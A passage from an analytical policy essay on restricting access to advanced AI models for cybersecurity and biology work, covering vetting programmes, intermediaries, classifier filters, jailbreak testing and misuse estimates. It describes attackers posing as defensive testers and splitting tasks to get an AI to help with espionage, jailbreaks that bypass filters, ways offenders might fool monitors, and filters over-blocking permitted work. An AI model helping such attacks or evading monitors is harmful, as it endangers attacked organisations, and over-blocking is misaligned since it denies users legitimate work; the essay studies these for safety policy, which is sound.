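To get that as an in-house team, the hospital would have to prove that it has a serious security programme, name its testing team and the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need either certified testers, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted report from an earlier test. A large hospital group might manage this, but the regional hospital, with its small IT department, almost certainly couldn't.

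Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead. The firm then needs another approval before it can serve clients, usually as a "managed service", which is almost exactly what a specialist intermediary provides. Under the terms, the firm's staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

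OpenAI has ended up with something similar. It forbids ordinary Daybreak members from extending their access to customers, but has a separate partner programme for that. TechRadar reported that approved security companies can use the models in their own products and services for clients.

Both programmes therefore already allow intermediaries, but with lighter checks on each job than supporters of a few specialist units want. Anthropic approves the firm and the service, and leaves the firm to check each client's authority. A specialist unit would have to verify that authority and get a second approval for every job. Checking every job catches more but takes longer, and no developer could do it for thousands of members.

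### Checking scientists

The biology programmes are smaller and less open. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers only selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the safeguards still block help with weaponisation, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. It also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to vetted organisations.

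In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable models were still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the less capable Opus models. By then Anthropic was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later said the programme would give access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, and the company expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

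A different Anthropic offer suggests how a developer might check many scientists. In August the company made 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions available to research laboratories. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute proves who they are, and can then add the other members. The offer doesn't unlock anything dangerous, so a mistake costs Anthropic only money. For a high-risk capability, the head of the laboratory would have to vouch for each member and tell the developer when someone left.

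*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for AI models that design or analyse biological molecules, makes this kind of vouching the base of a three-tier scheme. The tiers are layers of protection used together, not levels of access as in the cybersecurity programmes. Research institutions vet their own scientists and take responsibility for them. The developer then screens the model's output, for example by comparing a designed sequence with those of known threats. The developer also monitors each user's behaviour over time for work that doesn't fit the stated project.

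The layers partly make up for one another's gaps. If screening misses a dangerous molecule because it resembles nothing on file, the developer still knows who asked for it and which institution vouched for them. But institutions vary widely in how carefully they vet people, and vouching works badly for a scientist at a start-up or in a country where the developer knows none of the universities.

NTI, a non-profit founded to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026. Managed access means matching the checks on users to the risk of the tool. A program that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins could stay open to everyone, while one that helps redesign a virus would go only to people with a verified need for it. Most biologists would then face no checks, provided that someone can rate a tool's risk before its release.

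The Biosecurity Data Levels would apply the restriction earlier, to the data developers use to train a model. Most biological data would sit at the lowest of five levels and remain open. Controls would tighten towards the highest level, which covers the data most likely to teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous to people. Approved researchers could still work with restricted data under supervision.

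One clear advantage of restricting data over restricting users is that a developer can publish a model with much less worry if it never learnt from the dangerous data, because no trick prompt can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The protection is incomplete, since anyone who obtains the data could later train an open-weight model on it, and a capable model may work out some of the missing information from related data. The approach would probably do little for cybersecurity, where the ability to write exploits builds on ordinary programming skill.

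### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

Biologists have already tried to share dangerous information with vetted people only, and the attempt failed because there was no system for doing it. In 2011 two research groups found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

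In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The government said it was working on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. Many people had such a need, including staff at laboratories that monitor bird flu, who wanted to know which mutations to look for in poultry samples.

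No working system existed for sharing the full papers only with approved readers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in dozens of countries, and who would check them. There was also no obvious way to stop an approved reader from forwarding the file. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because the participants didn't think a sharing system could be set up quickly. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

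The missing system was only one reason for the reversal. The revised papers and further information from the authors also persuaded board members that the immediate danger was smaller, and the public health benefit larger, than they had thought. But without that system, the option many people had preferred in December was never really available. AI developers should therefore build and test their vetting before they have a model that needs it.

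AI developers can also end a user's access to a hosted model, though they can't take back what the user has already learnt. The journals lacked this advantage, because an approved reader of a scientific paper keeps the copy for good.

### Who would pay to host the tools

That advantage depends on someone hosting the model, and many biological AI tools come from university laboratories that can't afford to host them. Publishing a tool's code and trained parameters costs a laboratory almost nothing. A laboratory that keeps the tool on its own servers has to pay for computing every time someone uses it, check applicants, protect the parameters from theft and answer complaints. Someone has to keep doing this after the grant ends and the student who wrote the tool leaves.

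The objection is strong against expecting each laboratory to run its own access programme, but much weaker against a shared service. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that hosts many developers' models. This would spread the cost of security and vetting, and a scientist could go through one check for several tools. OpenSAFELY's researchers already share a secure environment in this way. Only the riskiest tools would need such a host, which would also limit the cost.

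Somebody still has to pay for hosting, and research funders are the obvious candidates. They could require hosting for high-risk tools and include the cost in the grant, much as they might pay for a specialised laboratory. Unless they do, an academic developer who is worried about misuse has to choose between publishing the tool, when careers in science depend on publishing, and keeping it from everyone else.

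## The case for broad access with safeguards in the model

A developer that hosts its own model can also let anyone use it, without requiring them to apply, and block only the requests that could lead to serious harm. Such requests are a small part of what people ask. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its filters caught most questions about biology and chemistry and a good deal of security work. Even so, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In those sessions, the public got practically the same performance as the vetted users of Mythos 5.

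In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, Mowshowitz told people who resented the filters that "the alternative to Fable was never Mythos." Anthropic was not going to release an unfiltered model to the public, so without the filters everyone would have stayed on the weaker Claude Opus. A user whom the filters send back to Opus in one session out of twenty is still better off in the other nineteen.

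Small organisations have the most to gain from broad access because they can't get on a list of approved users. The regional hospital would almost certainly fail Anthropic's requirements for penetration testers, but its engineer can open Fable today and have it look for flaws in the scripts that carry test results between departments. Fable 5.2 also costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview, at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes open-source tools, reported that Fable 5 found and fixed bugs in a small library he had built years earlier, which nobody would have put on a list of critical software.

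Wide use also exposes faults in the safeguards. Fable 5's launch documents described a policy of applying safeguards to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Willison noted that Anthropic apologised and made those safeguards visible after a public outcry. A few dozen partners busy with their own code would have been less likely to force that change.

### One model under two names

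Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. Besides refusal training and monitoring, Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flags a request or answer, a weaker model responds instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

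For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the four categories into which the classifiers sort requests.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware that spreads by itself | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
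| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

The hospital's penetration test falls into the second category, which Anthropic blocks on Fable because the classifiers can't determine who is asking or what authority they have. Broad access with filters therefore still requires another arrangement, such as a verification programme or an intermediary, for people who need the blocked capabilities.

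The filters also block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so that a slightly disguised attack is still blocked. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

Even a narrow margin would block far more honest users than attackers, because there are so many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches 99% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stops. The share of attackers may well be higher among applicants to a verification programme, but a public service has to filter everyone.

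### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic built the filters quickly. It released the model to the public on 9 June, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the final month before release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

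Three days after the release, the company suspended both models because of a US export order, which followed a report of a way to bypass the filters. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic next narrowed its biology safeguards. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, since the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to block, and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses with advice from outside experts. They then generated new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that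 it still caught dangerous material. Fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. The classifier mostly stopped flagging patients' questions about laboratory results and students' questions about cells, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the reductions as an answer to one of developers' major criticisms. The 60% reflects both more accurate filters and a more permissive policy, since Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those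 on Claude Opus 5, because a more capable model seemed to need a wider safety margin.

The arrangement was much the same in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the safeguards made release to all users possible. Flagged cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

### What a wrongly blocked request costs

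Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts every session in which the filters fired, rightly or wrongly, and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the filters block. If 3% of sessions were security work and the filters interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

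People who do that work reported a much heavier burden. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw, frequently triggered the fallback. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work responding to break-ins, detecting attacks and doing basic forensics. Anthropic's list classes most of that work as benign, so the filters were blocking things the company meant to allow.

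A user whose request is blocked usually still gets an answer, and Opus 4.8 may be good enough for reading a log file. CyberScoop called its cybersecurity abilities impressive though not unique. Blocks are more disruptive when they interrupt a long job. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards were triggered. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the vetted version, scored 60.9%. The filters therefore seem to have lost the public version roughly one in twelve of the tasks that the vetted version could do.

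Biologists lose more, and their loss has grown with each release. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September against 29.0% for Opus 5. By November Fable 5.2 had reached 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but blocked biology questions still went to Opus 5. The benchmark covers several sciences, so the gap is only a rough measure of what a virologist loses. Anthropic's example of useful research that looks dangerous is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist planning similar work today would probably get answers from Opus 5.

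Security staff face a similar problem. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, higher than Mythos 5.1, so a newer fallback model would also need strong filters. That is probably why blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already released by June. As ordinary models become dangerous too, a developer has to either send blocked requests to increasingly outdated models or build filters that make fewer mistakes.

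### The argument for no gate at all

Many defenders of open science and open-weight models would remove access restrictions altogether. In their view, science works because anyone can repeat a result, examine the instrument that produced it and build a better one. But the owner of a hosted model can change it or switch it off. A researcher who ran an experiment on Fable 5 on 11 June could not have repeated it on the 13th, and by September the filters would have treated some of her questions differently. With published weights, she could keep the version she used, adapt it to her field, and run it on a hospital's own computers so that patient records never left the building. She could also examine the model's inner workings for dangers instead of relying on the developer's account.

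They also argue that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. Security researchers have long published flaws once the maker has had time to fix them, reasoning that far more people use the information to repair systems than to break into them. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for vulnerability reports. Supporters of open weights apply it to the tools as well, and object on principle to a few companies deciding what everyone else may investigate.

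Their other main argument concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The June episode gives them some good evidence. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce it. The public had lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a capability that other models already had. On biology, defenders of openness say that a would-be poisoner or terrorist lacks materials and laboratory skill more than information, so governments should control the materials.

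This case is persuasive for abilities that many models already have, and Anthropic partly follows it by letting Fable find flaws that other tools can also find. It is much weaker for new abilities. An attacker can use a new exploit the same day, whereas the maintainers in Project Glasswing took months to fix a fraction of what the model found, and there may be no defense against a new pathogen. The developer also can't take back published weights if the optimists are wrong. How often they are wrong depends on how long a leading model stays ahead of the open ones.

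### Filters that people can defeat

Supporters of openness and supporters of strict control both object that determined people get around filters. If so, filters mostly burden honest users. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this across a range of harmful tasks. Because an attacker needs to find only one, the developer has to anticipate them all. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

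Tests show that Fable 5's filters are hard to bypass but not secure. One outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. SC Media reports that an automated attacker that could back up and try again succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic ones.

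Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours. But 25 people could put in 1,000 hours in a working week, and a criminal gang or a hostile state could keep that up for many weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial period of testing. Nobody had reported a complete one by 30 June. In September, after two outside organisations and an automated testing service had attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic had still found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

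Supporters reply that a filter doesn't have to be unbeatable. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Its draft severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much new ability they give, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

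Delay is a reasonable defence against extortionists, who need to attack many victims to make money and so give the developer many chances to notice them. It is a poorer defence in biology, where one good answer might be all an attacker needs, and banning the account afterwards would be too late. Banning accounts has limits in any field. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts.

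Detection also requires a record of what people asked, which Anthropic lacks for customers exempt from its data retention. Its planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would keep the conversations in the customer's cloud storage and scan them automatically. By default, the customer's staff would review anything suspicious.

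## Whether fewer hands mean less misuse

Filters and account bans deal with a capability that many people can already reach. Supporters of specialist intermediaries would rather cut the number of people, and simple arithmetic seems to favour them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who operates a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. If 30 people in a few specialist units have access, the chance of at least one misuse that year is about 0.3%. If 20,000 verified users have access, it is about 86%. (The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's chance of misuse and n is the number of people.)

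The comparison holds even if the guess about individuals is far off. On average, 20,000 such users would produce two misusers a year. To match that, each of 30 operators would need roughly a 1 in 15 chance of becoming a misuser every year. A unit's operators may well be riskier than ordinary users, since a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would know exactly whom to bribe or threaten, but it is hard to believe they are more than 600 times riskier.

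Outsiders can also misuse a unit by deceiving it. If 20 malicious requests reach the units in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Nearly all the risk then comes from the requests, and the number of operators hardly matters. To bring the risk of at least one passing below 10%, the units would have to stop about 199 of every 200 malicious requests.

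The 64% and the 86% aren't directly comparable, because impostors would apply for verified accounts too. If 20 tried, each with the same 5% chance of success, the verification programme would average three misusers a year (two insiders and one impostor), compared with one for the units. An impostor with an account could also keep using it until somebody noticed, while one who fooled a unit would get a single report.

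### What the sums leave out

These sums assume that one person's misuse, or one forged request's success, doesn't change the odds for the next. Real failures tend to cluster. A thief who breaks into a company's login system may get all its accounts at once. Or suppose all 20 malicious requests rely on the same kind of forged letter, and there is a 5% chance that the specialists can't recognise it. The chance of any success is then 5% instead of 64%, but when the forgery works, all 20 requests pass. The average is one success a year in both cases, so averages are a safer basis for comparison than the chance of "at least one". Attackers who learn from each refusal would raise the average, while units that warn one another after a refusal would lower it.

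The sums also count incidents without weighting them by harm. Someone who deceives a unit gets a report from which a reviewer has removed the working exploit. If the report does a tenth as much harm as the exploit would, one deceived request a year does a twentieth of the harm of two users who each misuse one exploit. The reduction would probably be smaller in biology, because a virologist usually wants knowledge, and removing the dangerous part of a report may mean removing the answer.

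A dishonest operator inside a unit is a much worse case, so the 0.3% is a small chance of a large loss. The operator has the unfiltered model, the exploits it has written and a list of every client's weak points, and might do more damage than dozens of dishonest users with one account each.

### Catching users who have to ask many times

Some estimates also support direct access. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes that a developer keep dangerous biology out of its main model and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Users would prove their identity, for instance with a passport. AI monitors would read the queries and answers, and human experts would check the most suspicious, perhaps 0.1% of the total. The developer would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking a biological weapon and refer them to the FBI.

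Greenblatt assumed that would-be bioterrorists who aren't top experts would need many hours of advice. Suppose they need 100 answers, and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance of getting all 100 answers unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch about 99.4% of offenders before they finish.

A monitor that misses 95% of harmful queries therefore does very well here, while a unit that wrongly passes only 5% of malicious requests fails in most years. This is because the unit fails if it passes a single malicious request, whereas the monitor has to catch only one of an offender's queries. With more than 200 offenders, one would probably still evade the monitor. Greenblatt's answer was to shut down the service or tighten it considerably if the FBI had more than three investigations open.

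The calculation fails if an offender needs only a few answers. With the same 5% chance of detection per answer, the developer catches 40% of offenders who need ten answers and 5% of those who need one. Greenblatt acknowledged that between one and 30 really good answers could be dangerous, doubted that they would help bioterrorists much, and noted that the whole disagreement might depend on this question. A commenter replied that a handful of answers could be enough if the model were better than human experts. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested having a person screen every request, which is a large part of what a specialist intermediary does.

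Catching offenders through repeated queries also depends on the monitors' misses being independent. An offender who fools the monitors once may be able to fool them every time. If 5% of offenders use tricks that the monitors always catch and the rest use tricks that the monitors never catch, the developer catches only 5% of offenders, however many queries each one sends. Greenblatt hoped that a varied set of monitors would make such tricks rare, and that bans would stop offenders from finding them by trial and error. Under the proposal, outside teams would test this by trying to get about 50 harmful queries past the system.

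Greenblatt expected the numbers to be even more favourable for hacking. Many thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that wasn't far better than they were would mainly make their labour cheaper, and a developer might keep the damage under $100 million even if it let through nearly 100,000 criminal queries. That assumption was fair for the models of early 2024, but it fits Mythos Preview badly. A single request that gets through may now be worth a great deal to an attacker, because Mythos Preview can join several small flaws into a working attack and one instruction can set an agent to work for hours.

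### Pathogen laboratories and the anthrax letters

The United States has restricted access to dangerous pathogens for more than two decades. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it holds listed microbes or toxins, and the FBI checks the records of each person who will have access. The law excludes, among others, fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and people who use illegal drugs. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, employers must also assess whether staff are trustworthy and keep watching for warning signs. Approved scientists handle the pathogens themselves, so this is vetted direct access, though the group is fairly small and the restrictions have hindered some research.

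Several thousand people hold approval at any one time. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse a year, they would have carried out ten or more attacks since the checks began, but no case is publicly known. Careful vetting in a small profession can probably do much better than that hypothetical rate. Misusing an exploit is a different temptation, though, because it can make money, can be done from home, and doesn't require a willingness to kill strangers.

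The best-known insider case came before those personal checks existed. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who had worked for two decades at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

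If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of a small number of people the government already trusted. Giving fewer people access reduces the chance of including such a person but doesn't eliminate it, and one person can do very great harm. The vetting had also been poor. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed Ivins's records and found that his psychiatric history should have ruled out a clearance. The FBI also pointed to the long hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. An AI unit that requires a second approval and has a colleague watch each run would guard against this kind of unsupervised work.

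A small group should also make a culprit easier to find. Investigators matched the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, which narrowed the suspects to the people who could have taken material from it. But there were more than 100 of them, the case took nearly seven years, and the government paid a settlement to another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it had wrongly pursued. Nobody can reconstruct every visit to a flask, but an AI unit's log should make the search easier.

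### Companies that print DNA to order

DNA synthesis companies work much more like specialist intermediaries than pathogen laboratories do. But they compete for business, and they send back the material itself, with nothing removed.

Researchers assembled poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Private groups responded in the mid-2000s by developing screening software that companies could choose to use, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The software compares an order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Under a 2024 US framework, summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies chose their own software and looked for "sequences of concern", mainly those that best matched a regulated pathogen or toxin. In its guidance, HHS, the US health department, told them to verify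 that a customer was legitimate when an order contained such a sequence. The customer check depended heavily on the sequence check, because a dangerous order that the software missed might not prompt any questions about the buyer.

Tests have found serious gaps in screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers orders that screening should have stopped, and reported in 2024 that 36 had filled them. That failure rate is far higher than the 5% in the invented example. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is about as good as the invented example, but it came only after a friendly team had found the problem.

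The standard may slip again as AI improves. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI agents may leave many current screening procedures inadequate unless somebody updates them. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for an attacker to work out which supplier might let an order through.

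That last aim matters because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Screening costs money and turns away customers, so competition gives suppliers a reason to skip it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards. Some manufacturers have asked for the same rules to apply to everyone. In June 2026, their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

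AI intermediaries that competed for clients would face similar pressure. Even if all of them were equally careful, an attacker refused by one could try the next. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success at each of five intermediaries that don't share records, the overall chance is about 23%. Sharing records of refusals or having fewer intermediaries would lower it.

A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require organisations that receive federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.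 Until now, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will now test both suppliers and screening services with mock attacks.

The policy also requires new benchtop machines in customers' laboratories to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a reason to monitor their own staff. An AI developer could create a similar incentive by suspending an organisation when one of its members misuses the model.

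The rules don't take full effect until October 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work. They don't cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money, and suppliers that serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays two further concerns from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply to new ones, while many older ones are already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

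### False testers, stolen keys and an early breach

Attackers have already used a false professional identity to get help from an AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

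A specialist who phoned any of the 30 targets would have learnt that it had ordered no such test. The case is therefore good evidence for checking authority outside the chat, which an intermediary does for each job and a verification programme mostly does not. It also partly supports Greenblatt's argument. The volume of activity, thousands of requests at its peak, eventually triggered detection, but by then the group had got into several organisations. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

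An identity check might have done less against this group, because a government can set up a real security firm. Criminals can also build real credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies the same person had broken into and extorted. A record of finding flaws is close to the evidence Anthropic accepts from testing firms. Passing a check is also weak evidence of later conduct, as spyware makers found after selling to vetted governments.

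The same report illustrates the danger of having many accounts. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner may have been honest and able to pass any background check. The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's verification programme should end such use sooner, unless the thief can steal the replacement too.

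Restricting a model to a short list of organisations didn't keep everyone else out either, if press reports are right. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The story, which relied on an unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. According to The Next Web, the company also said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access extended beyond that vendor.

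David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, thought that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). He reckoned that thousands of people had access across the 40 or so organisations on the list. Counting organisations can therefore make a programme look much smaller than it is. If 5,000 people had access, the invented rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a 39% chance of at least one misuse in a year.

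However, the reported route ran through one of Anthropic's vendors and might have existed even if the company had given no partner access. An intermediary would have its own contractors and computer suppliers, and each would need the same vetting as the people who type the prompts. Harm can also occur without a dishonest person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case to the three misconfigured tests that the company had disclosed in July.

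### How much misuse there was to prevent

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. The number is only a rough gauge of misuse when almost anyone can open an account, because it leaves out people Anthropic didn't catch and may count some people more than once. Still, it suggests that 20 malicious requests a year could be far too low a guess. If even a tenth of those account holders each sent one request to a specialist unit, and each had a 5% chance of passing its checks, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Many probably wouldn't try, since a unit that phones its clients and keeps their names is much less inviting than a website.

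Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. None of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is encouraging, but it does little to show that restricting access works better than filtering, because Mythos was used by vetted organisations and Fable by the general public, and the report found almost no misuse of either. The evidence is also limited because Fable was public for less than three months of the period and Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed.

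The attackers in those cases used the ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude to set up fake login pages, sort stolen files and rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic concluded that AI adds more danger by speeding up every stage of an attack than by writing new exploits. If so, much of the present misuse would continue even if the best exploit-writing model were confined to a few units, though confining it would still guard against attacks that only the strongest models make possible.

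The best direct evidence on misuse by beginners in biology comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The stand-in virus they used doesn't cause disease. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

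Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

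The trial suggests that keeping those models away from beginners would have prevented little, but so few people in either group finished that it can't rule out a fairly large effect. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI and were given no specialised biology tools, and the models were more than a year older than those of late 2026.

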